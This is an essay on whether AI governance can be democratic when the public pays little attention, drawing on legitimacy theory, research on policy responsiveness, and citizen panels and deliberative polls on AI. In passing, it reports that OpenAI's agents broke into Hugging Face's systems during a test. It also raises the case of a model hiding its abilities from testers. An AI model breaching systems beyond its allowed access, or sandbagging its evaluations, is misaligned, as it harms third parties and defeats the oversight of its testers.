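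An AI safety regulator would have neither the central bank's monthly inflation figure nor the FDA's clinical trials. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without a regulator, and a good regulator halves it. Over ten years:

chance of no catastrophe without the regulator: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

chance of no catastrophe with it: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the regulator was effective. People could judge the results much sooner for more ordinary harms, such as chatbots giving children dangerous advice.

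The choice of experts is also a problem, because AI experts as a group are far more excited about the technology than the public is. Voters might reasonably let them decide how to test a model, but not how much risk is worth taking.

When nobody can judge the outcome of a policy, its legitimacy has to depend more on procedure. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt adds "throughput" to Scharpf's input and output legitimacy, meaning how well officials run the process between participation and result, including how open they are and whom they consult. The political theorists Erman and Furendal (2024) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that writing on AI often treats good governance as whatever produces good outcomes and avoids bad ones, and so risks overlooking procedure. The case for output legitimacy shows that the public need not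 authorise every AI rule, but it does not remove the need for accountability, and it is weakest for the catastrophic risks that many safety researchers care about most.

### Citizens who watch for trouble

The expectation that citizens should follow the main decisions is newer than elections. In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the sociologist Michael Schudson (1998) described how voters in colonial Virginia announced their choice aloud, usually for a member of the local elite, who then treated them to a glass of rum punch. Nineteenth-century voters supported a party much as people now support a college team. Between about 1880 and 1910, reformers introduced the ideal of the informed citizen who studies the issues alone. Turnout fell from 75–80% in the late nineteenth century to under 50% in the 1920s, and Schudson thinks the reforms were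 partly responsible.

Schudson proposed a less demanding ideal, the "monitorial" citizen, who scans the headlines and acts when something goes wrong. His example is a parent at a swimming pool who looks idle but is ready to jump in. People already leave firefighting and milk inspection to specialists, and Schudson saw no reason to demand more self-sufficiency in politics. On this view, low awareness of AI disputes might mean that the public is loosely following events and has not yet seen a reason to act.

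Such citizens depend on somebody to warn them. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, rejected the usual view that news should give them enough information to form an opinion on every major issue. Few people want that much, and those who do are often the least open to persuasion. In his data on the Nixon and Clinton scandals, well-informed partisans were more forgiving of their own party's president and harsher on the other's. The voters who switch sides between elections tend to know the least, so Zaller wanted a news standard that suited them.

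John Zaller proposed that mass news should work like a burglar alarm. Journalists would cover important matters dramatically and intensely, at irregular intervals and not too often, and give parties and interest groups room to argue. The idea comes from research on how Congress supervises federal agencies. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators seldom conduct "police patrols" to look for misconduct and prefer "fire alarms", such as public hearings at which aggrieved citizens can complain.

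Once alerted to an issue, citizens do not need to master it. Zaller cites Arthur Lupia's study of five complicated California ballot measures, in which voters who knew only where the opposing groups stood did nearly as well as voters who knew the details. This shortcut works poorly when people don't know the groups. Learning that Anthropic favoured an AI bill and OpenAI opposed it would help a voter little if she had heard of only one of them and didn't know what it wanted.

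In *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (2003), the political scientist Lance Bennett replied that journalists were already sounding alarms constantly, many of them about trivial matters. He cited research in which people who had given up on the news blamed its negative and sensational tone. He also objected that Zaller's standard did not penalize false alarms or offer a remedy when a real problem set off no alarm. Reporters tend to cover an issue in proportion to how openly powerful people fight over it, so a problem can go unreported when officials agree about it. It can also go unreported because it is too complicated or expensive to investigate.

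AI safety controversies lend some support to Bennett's argument. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became news when a cabinet secretary and a company fought in public, while the European Commission's proposal to delay its high-risk rules drew no comparable attention. In the Hugging Face break-in, neither company noticed the attack at first, so nobody could have warned the public while it was happening. The parents in Schudson's example can see the water and recognize drowning, but most people would not recognize danger if they were shown the inside of an AI laboratory.

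False alarms are harder to identify. A warning that AI might wipe out humanity within a decade isn't false just because nothing has happened after a year, but people who hear it every few months may stop listening.

A watchful public can hold AI companies and regulators to account if someone close to a problem can see and report it. The incident reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. They could do more for accountability than getting the average voter to follow AI policy, but they depend on companies noticing their own failures and reporting them honestly.

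In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that broader participation is not needed to make these decisions legitimate, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that participants would overlook moral problems and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the call. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

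Himmelreich's most persuasive objection here concerns resources. People with two jobs and small children would take part least, so a system that relied on volunteers would hear mostly from those with time to spare. His objection about duplication depends on existing institutions governing AI, but the United States still has no general federal law on AI safety. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. This explains some of the dispute, since the more democratic agencies Himmelreich wants would themselves be a way of democratising AI.

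### A general wish and a particular bill

The public doesn't notice most individual disputes and bills about AI. But Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI companies to be more careful and governments to be stricter. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Because its view has been so steady, the public has arguably told its representatives what it wants and can leave the details to them, as it does on most subjects.

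But legislators are fighting over the details. Some people would consider each of the Senate's September draft, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and the bill that Anthropic circulated "stricter rules", but each would give different people power over different companies.

Suppose 75% of voters want stricter rules but split equally among three bills. Each bill is then the first choice of 25% of voters, the same share that wants no new rules. Whichever bill passed, its sponsors would claim the support of 75% of voters, although two-thirds of those voters preferred a different bill. Actual public opinion is even less clear, because most people have never compared the bills.

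The public's general wish for AI regulation can still rule out some policies. If Congress had banned state AI laws for ten years without replacing them, it would have gone against the clearest view the public holds on the subject. Voters could also fairly complain if a decade passed without any federal rule. Majority support therefore gives lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but almost none to choose one serious bill over another.

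### Whether governments follow opinion anyway

Low public attention might matter less if politicians followed public opinion anyway, but the best-known test found little evidence that they do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy within four years of a poll about it, using polls from 1981 to 2002. They estimated support for each proposal among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and industries.

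On its own, the support of average citizens predicted policy quite well, but it hardly mattered once the statistical model also included the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% when interest groups went from strongly against to strongly for. Some journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for it.

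Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which made it hard for the model to separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and a similar method still estimated their influence as practically zero in over 20% of the trials. Gilens and Page rejected this test, arguing that the simulated data did not match theirs. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent. *When do the rich win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, likewise found that the rich won somewhat more often than the middle, but the difference was not statistically significant.

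Gilens responds to such win rates in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to an article by the political scientist Peter Enns. He distinguishes getting what one wants from having influence. People whose wishes happen to match those of the powerful will usually get what they want, but they have no protection when the match ends.

The latest challenge concerns Gilens's earlier practice of studying only proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection hides responsiveness through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each subset of the data disappears when the subsets are combined. In the invented figures below, each additional ten points of support among the poor raises a proposal's chance of adoption by about three points,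 whether the rich or the poor like the proposal more.

| Support among the poor | Chance of adoption, if the rich like it more | Chance of adoption, if the poor like it more | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | No such proposals | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | No such proposals | 30% | 30% |

The pooled column is flat, so a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the poor have no influence at all.

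Enns does not claim to have measured each income group's influence, because he thinks the groups' preferences overlap too much for anyone to do so with these data. When he treated the public as a whole, its support predicted policy about as strongly as business groups' positions did, and more strongly than mass-membership groups' positions. He also points out that a family at the 90th percentile earns about $155,000 a year, like two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The data therefore contain almost nothing about billionaires.

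In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes. In the invented table, as in the real data, proposals that the rich like more pass more often at any given level of support. Gelman thought this was close to what most people had understood by the claim that the rich rule. Enns doubted that this pattern was an advantage for the rich, because it also makes proposals that most of them oppose more likely to pass. On the evidence so far, ordinary opinion seems to have some influence, though some people's opinions probably count for more.

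None of this research deals with issues that get little public attention. The proposals Gilens and Page studied were all prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, as they acknowledge. A dispute over the wording of a testing standard would not have been in their data. The closest evidence comes from American states, where Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy was more likely to match opinion on issues that got more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) adds newer data on seven prominent health and immigration policies, where the mismatch between opinion and policy had shrunk somewhat and states were more likely to move towards the majority when it was lopsided.

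Opinion on AI safety is lopsided, which should increase its influence on policy, but the issue's low salience should weaken that effect. Policymaking is also strongly biased towards the status quo. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals with at least 80% support among middle-income Americans became policy only 47% of the time, so a popular federal rule on AI safety would probably have no better than even odds for that reason alone. Politicians may also act on what they expect voters to think later, as Arnold argued and as the Senate may have done with the moratorium. That gives an inattentive public some influence, but only over decisions that an election opponent could explain in an advertisement.

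### When everybody notices at once

More public attention does not always produce better law. Bennett's main example is crime in the early 1990s, when American television and newspapers carried more and more stories of savage violence even though murder rates were falling and other serious crime was flat. Politicians found that the subject roused voters, and many states passed "three strikes" laws that imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders, often for relatively minor offences. Bennett writes that these policies had little demonstrable effect on later crime rates.

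If low public attention makes governance undemocratic, then laws that legislators pass in response to strong public attention should be unusually legitimate. If some of those laws seem to be bad examples of democracy, then attention can't be enough. People also need roughly accurate information and some time to hear objections. Legislators under sudden pressure may also pass a law that is mostly symbolic. After an AI accident, for instance, they could require a warning label on every chatbot, which voters would see daily, without changing how new models are tested.

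Public alarm over thalidomide helped pass a stronger drug law in 1962, but the drafting had taken years. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill had run into heavy opposition. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, and by October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove their drugs worked before selling them.

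If public attention to AI surged, legislators would probably also look for bills that had already been drafted. The people who wrote those drafts while attention was low, Anthropic among them, would then have a great deal of influence over the resulting law. Low attention today therefore matters more than it seems to, because lobbyists may be settling the contents of a law that passes in a panic later.

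### Who speaks for a silent public

When the public pays little attention, campaigners on all sides claim its support. Industry groups have an obvious motive to do so, and safety advocates are open to the same suspicion. Gilens and Page found that the combined position of mass-membership groups had a correlation of only 0.12 with what average citizens wanted, while for business groups it was −0.10. Mass-membership groups were therefore a poor guide to public opinion, though slightly better than business groups. Most AI safety organisations are not membership groups and tend to be small non-profits that rely on donors.

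In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text, whose signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without broad public consent.

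The two conditions correspond closely to Scharpf's distinction, since scientific consensus concerns results and buy-in concerns participation. The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, and could require 51% or 80% support. Because the majorities that polls find on AI change with the wording of the question, a poll would be an equally bad way to decide whether to impose a ban or lift one.

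Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But the signatories chose themselves, so the list can't show what everyone else thinks. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' poll found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. According to a comment on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, the 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe. That matches the statement's scientific condition, but it doesn't show that people also want a public veto after the scientists are satisfied.

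An opponent could object that the signers demand public consent for building superintelligence but not for banning it. The usual answer is that people should need permission to expose others to danger but not to prevent that danger. Drug law works that way, since a new medicine stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective. But an elected legislature wrote that default into law, and the signers would need one to do the same. Their proposal would also reverse the effect of public inattention, which now allows companies to go ahead but would then keep them waiting.

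A further question is which public has to agree. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) holds that AI affects everyone, so its development should arguably be under democratic control. Yet a handful of countries are home to nearly all the leading companies. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) sets out three questions that any answer must address: what should be controlled, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance should come about. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) had noted that political scientists paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging global rules.

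Even if every American voter followed AI policy closely, a Kenyan would still have no vote on what OpenAI may release. Scharpf described the same problem on a smaller scale, where German interest rates affected French jobs but French voters had no say over them. A world parliament would not easily solve this if, as Scharpf thought, people accept majority rule only among those with whom they feel some common identity. Low attention is one of several obstacles to democratic AI governance, and probably not the main one for most people in the world.

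### When a company decides

All of this assumes that governments make the rules, but companies make many of the decisions that matter most for AI safety. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, urges people to resist attempts to present such decisions as purely technical. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons is a hard case, because Anthropic was unelected but held the more popular position.

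The Pentagon's claim rests on input legitimacy, since voters choose the president, the president chooses the defence secretary, and Congress makes the law. The administration wanted contracts to allow "all lawful uses", and a private company that adds its own limits can seem to overrule the voters. But most Americans agreed with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, and Congress had passed no general law on such weapons that could have settled the matter.

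A company usually doesn't need anyone's authorisation to refuse a sale, because its refusal doesn't bind the public. The Pentagon could go elsewhere, and on 27 February OpenAI announced a deal with it. Refusals become more like public rules when there is only one capable supplier, or when all the suppliers agree on the same limits. Releasing a dangerous model, however, can harm people who never bought it or agreed to anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that Hugging Face was not part of. The case for requiring public authorisation is therefore much stronger when a company decides to take a risk than when it declines a customer.

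Customers can hold a company to account to some extent. The Atlantic Council reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% overnight after OpenAI's announcement. How many users that represents depends on the usual rate. If two in every 1,000 users deleted the app on an ordinary day, about eight in 1,000 did so that day. Staff also have some leverage. OpenAI's head of hardware resigned, and nearly 40 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief in support of Anthropic's restrictions. But neither group represents the public, and people whom the military might watch or target cannot apply pressure by cancelling a subscription.

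Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that companies may strengthen values such as accountability and transparency, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. That seems right about Anthropic, even if one likes its position. By Gilens's distinction, most Americans got what they wanted from the company by coincidence, and would have had no say if its executives had decided the other way. If Congress wrote the two restrictions into law, neither a new chief executive nor a new defence secretary could drop them without going back to Congress, where opponents would have a chance to alert the public.

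## Citizen panels as a substitute for mass attention

Most people will never follow AI policy closely, but a government or a company can pay a small group to study it for several days. The members of this citizen panel are chosen by lot to mirror the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgment, which supporters hope shows what the public would want if it followed the issue closely.

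### How a panel works

The Belgian government convened a panel on AI in early 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. In its report *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency writes that the organisers invited 16,200 randomly chosen people, and 1,170 (about 7%) volunteered. They then drew 60 members from the volunteers to roughly match the country on language, region, sex and education. They reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, many of whom were about to vote for the first time. Each member received €320, and the organisers provided child care and hotel rooms for those who needed them.

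Balancing the sample corrects only part of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each stage of a similar process in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 44% had a university-level education, and the share was 49% among the 177 who were willing to give up four days. A weighted draw reduced the share to 37.5% among the 40 final members. But the 734 were only about a tenth of the people the organisers had written to, and a weighted draw cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as curiosity about AI.

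The members then learn about the subject. On the Belgian panel's first weekend, they saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and experts answered questions the members had written. On the second weekend, they split into small groups to discuss themes they had chosen, including work, health and defence. On the third weekend, experts criticised their drafts, and the members voted on each message before it went into the final text.

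Finally, the body that commissioned the panel should say publicly which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. Most commissioners are not required to do this.

### How it differs from polls and consultations

An ordinary poll records the answers people give on the day, including the unsettled ones that Converse worried about. In a public consultation, a government publishes its plans and invites anyone to comment. Respondents select themselves, so lobbyists and campaigners usually supply much of the detailed comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to what citizens tell them about AI.

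James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Several hundred people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. A control group fills in both questionnaires without attending, so that researchers can separate the effect of the event from that of the month's news. The poll reports the percentages giving each answer before and after the event. Participants don't have to agree on anything, whereas a citizen panel normally produces a text that its members have approved.

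### What panels on AI have recommended

The Belgian panel had to say how AI should develop in Europe and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. It approved nine messages almost unanimously, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that a human should stay involved in AI decisions. It also called the power of a few mostly non-European companies a possible danger to democracy.

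The 40 Swiss members met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. An Irish jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. It made 25 recommendations and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

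Companies have mostly used deliberative polls. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford to ask 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should treat their users. After a weekend of discussion, large majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots using past conversations if the user knew about it, but far fewer did if the user did not know. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a second forum that Meta and Stanford held in 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

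According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, gathered about 1,000 people in 2023 to draft a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model. Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's proposals, without the briefings and expert sessions of a panel. Anthropic trained one model on the result and another on its own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias and did about equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

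Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll held in late 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that helps make decisions in areas such as employment and housing. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses if users had safeguards such as final approval.

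The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants give their opinions and reasons through an AI-enabled interface. The format is closer to a repeated survey than to a panel, because it doesn't bring a balanced group together for days of study. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports surprisingly high trust in AI chatbots. The project is using the answers to test how well language models predict the views of particular groups.

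### How far opinions moved

The table gives average scores or percentages for participants in three of these exercises. The last is a 2025 forum that Meta organised with Stanford, in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices.

| Exercise | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | "I trust artificial intelligence" (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | The development of AI worries me (out of 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
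| Belgian panel, 2024 | AI threatens employment (out of 5) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Meta forum, 2023, Americans | AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Meta forum, 2023, Americans | Chatbots repeat biases in their training data | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| Meta forum, 2023, Americans | Chatbots spread more fake news | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Meta forum, 2025, Americans | AI has a positive impact | 38.2% | 47.2% |

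Participants generally left feeling better about AI, although the Americans in 2023 also became more likely to notice one of its faults. The Belgian changes are the largest but the least reliable, since the panel had 60 members and no control group. Its organisers warn against generalising from them. The Belgian members' fear for jobs roughly halved, yet their final text still listed unemployment and lost pay among the risks. None of the questions in the table concerned AI escaping human control or the testing of models before release, so the results provide little evidence of how deliberation would affect opinion on most AI safety controversies.

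Some of the change would probably have happened anyway. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2023 participants with the control group on 36 proposals. The two groups' changes differed significantly on four proposals in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. About two would differ by chance in each country.

The largest American difference was on letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Participants' average support fell by 0.97 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The comparison implies that the control group's fell by about 0.37, so more than a third of the change may not have come from the discussion.

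Americans in the 2025 forum started 11.6 points less positive about AI than those in the 2023 forum, and even after deliberating they were less positive than the 2023 group had been at the start. The two forums had different participants, so some of the gap may be chance, but two years of news and daily experience seem to have mattered more than the deliberation. A panel's judgment on AI could therefore go out of date quickly.

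### Fishkin's case and Lafont's objection

Fishkin starts from Anthony Downs's argument that ignorance of politics is rational because one vote hardly ever decides an election. A busy person therefore has little reason to study an AI bill. In a group of a dozen people, each voice counts, and the organisers provide the time and the information. Fishkin argues that if the participants are a fair sample, their answers afterwards show what the public would think under good conditions. Participants answer privately, which reduces the pressure to agree with the group.

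The 2023 forum offers some support for this. Separate groups in four countries all shifted by similar amounts against letting chatbots secretly use past conversations, which would be unlikely if deliberation moved people at random. Chang and colleagues go further, claiming that the results generalise to each country's population.

That claim is too strong. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans from its opt-in panel, and 393 completed the forum. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas many adults had not heard of ChatGPT when Pew asked seven months earlier. Weighting by age and education would not remove this difference in interest. The control group has the same problem because its members also volunteered.

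Participants may also learn less than the phrase "informed opinion" implies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that, in the 2025 forum, the share who could pick the right description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. This lack of knowledge hardly matters for judging whether AI glasses should record strangers, but it would matter more in a dispute about whether a model had hidden its abilities from its testers.

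The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to panels that are perfectly representative and well taught. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that following a panel's recommendations would require everyone else to defer blindly. Members who change their minds after hearing the evidence no longer think like the people they were chosen to mirror. The rest of the public hasn't been through the same process and can't vote the members out if it dislikes the result. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, quote her conclusion that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

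The American figures on past conversations illustrate her point. Before the forum, participants favoured letting chatbots use them secretly by 44% to 36%, and afterwards they opposed it by 52% to 34%. If Congress banned the practice because of this result, Americans who still favoured it would learn only that a few hundred strangers had changed their minds. They might find the participants' reasons convincing, but then they would be persuaded by those reasons and not by the panel's authority.

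A defender could reply that voters can treat a panel as a source of advice, much as Lupia's Californian voters relied on where interest groups stood. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system, and surveys found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. The proposal won nearly 58% in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% it needed. A defender could also point out that people already defer to strangers on juries, but this reply is weaker because a jury applies existing law, while a panel on AI would help to decide what the law should be.

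Lafont accepts this use of panels. She thinks they can show the public that its first reaction might change on closer consideration, and so start a wider debate. Ireland's assembly on abortion worked roughly this way, since the government put the question to a referendum in 2018 and about two-thirds of voters approved the change.

Fishkin's claim about what people would think can therefore be right without giving a panel the authority to decide. For a legislator, a well-run deliberative poll on AI is probably better evidence of informed opinion than an ordinary poll, as long as she takes into account who volunteered. She still has to persuade the people who didn't take part.

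### Sponsors, follow-up and publicity

The sponsor usually chooses the question, which can decide much of the outcome. Meta's forums asked how chatbots and glasses should behave, not whether a company should build more powerful models at all. In the Belgian case, a Microsoft representative sat on the oversight committee, and two more were among the speakers and advisers. Petit and Oleart, who observed that panel, call the practice "citizenwashing" because the panel's conclusions largely matched existing European policy on investing in the technology. They accept that agreeing with policy is not a fault in itself, but argue that large technology companies had helped shape the policy.

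But the Belgian members chose their own themes, and a large technology company would probably not have asked for their warning about monopolies. Stanford had outside academics and non-profits check the briefing materials for its 2025 forum on agents. A stronger safeguard would be to let opponents write some of the questions and pick some of the experts, as AIPI did when it polled Californians with Dean Ball. Participants' impressions are also worth collecting. In the 2025 forum on wearables, 20% agreed that the AI-moderated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group.

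Sponsors can also ignore the result. European negotiators had already settled the AI Act when the Belgian panel first met. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, wrote that the panel's vision was meant to inspire the next European Commission and that the Belgian government could use it, which commits neither to anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Outsiders can at least trace the principle Anthropic added to its constitution, though the effect is small.

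A body that commissions a panel can commit in advance to answering every recommendation in public. In Belgium's German-speaking region, which has a permanent citizens' council, the parliament must explain why it rejects a proposal. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) names Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen as cities that have also made panels a permanent part of government. National governments have been slower on AI. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

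The lack of publicity is harder to fix, because a panel on AI depends on the same news media that give AI safety so little space. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and the members wrote that the lack of interest surprised them. A minister can use a panel's report that nobody else has read, but the panel can't start the wider argument Lafont wants unless people hear about it. Fishkin's first deliberative poll, held in Britain in 1994, had the television broadcaster Channel 4 as a partner.

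Some advocates now want citizen panels on a global scale. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. That would deal with the sponsor problem and give a voice to countries that have no say over American companies. But no government would have a duty to answer the assembly, so its influence on the companies would depend on how many people knew what it had decided.
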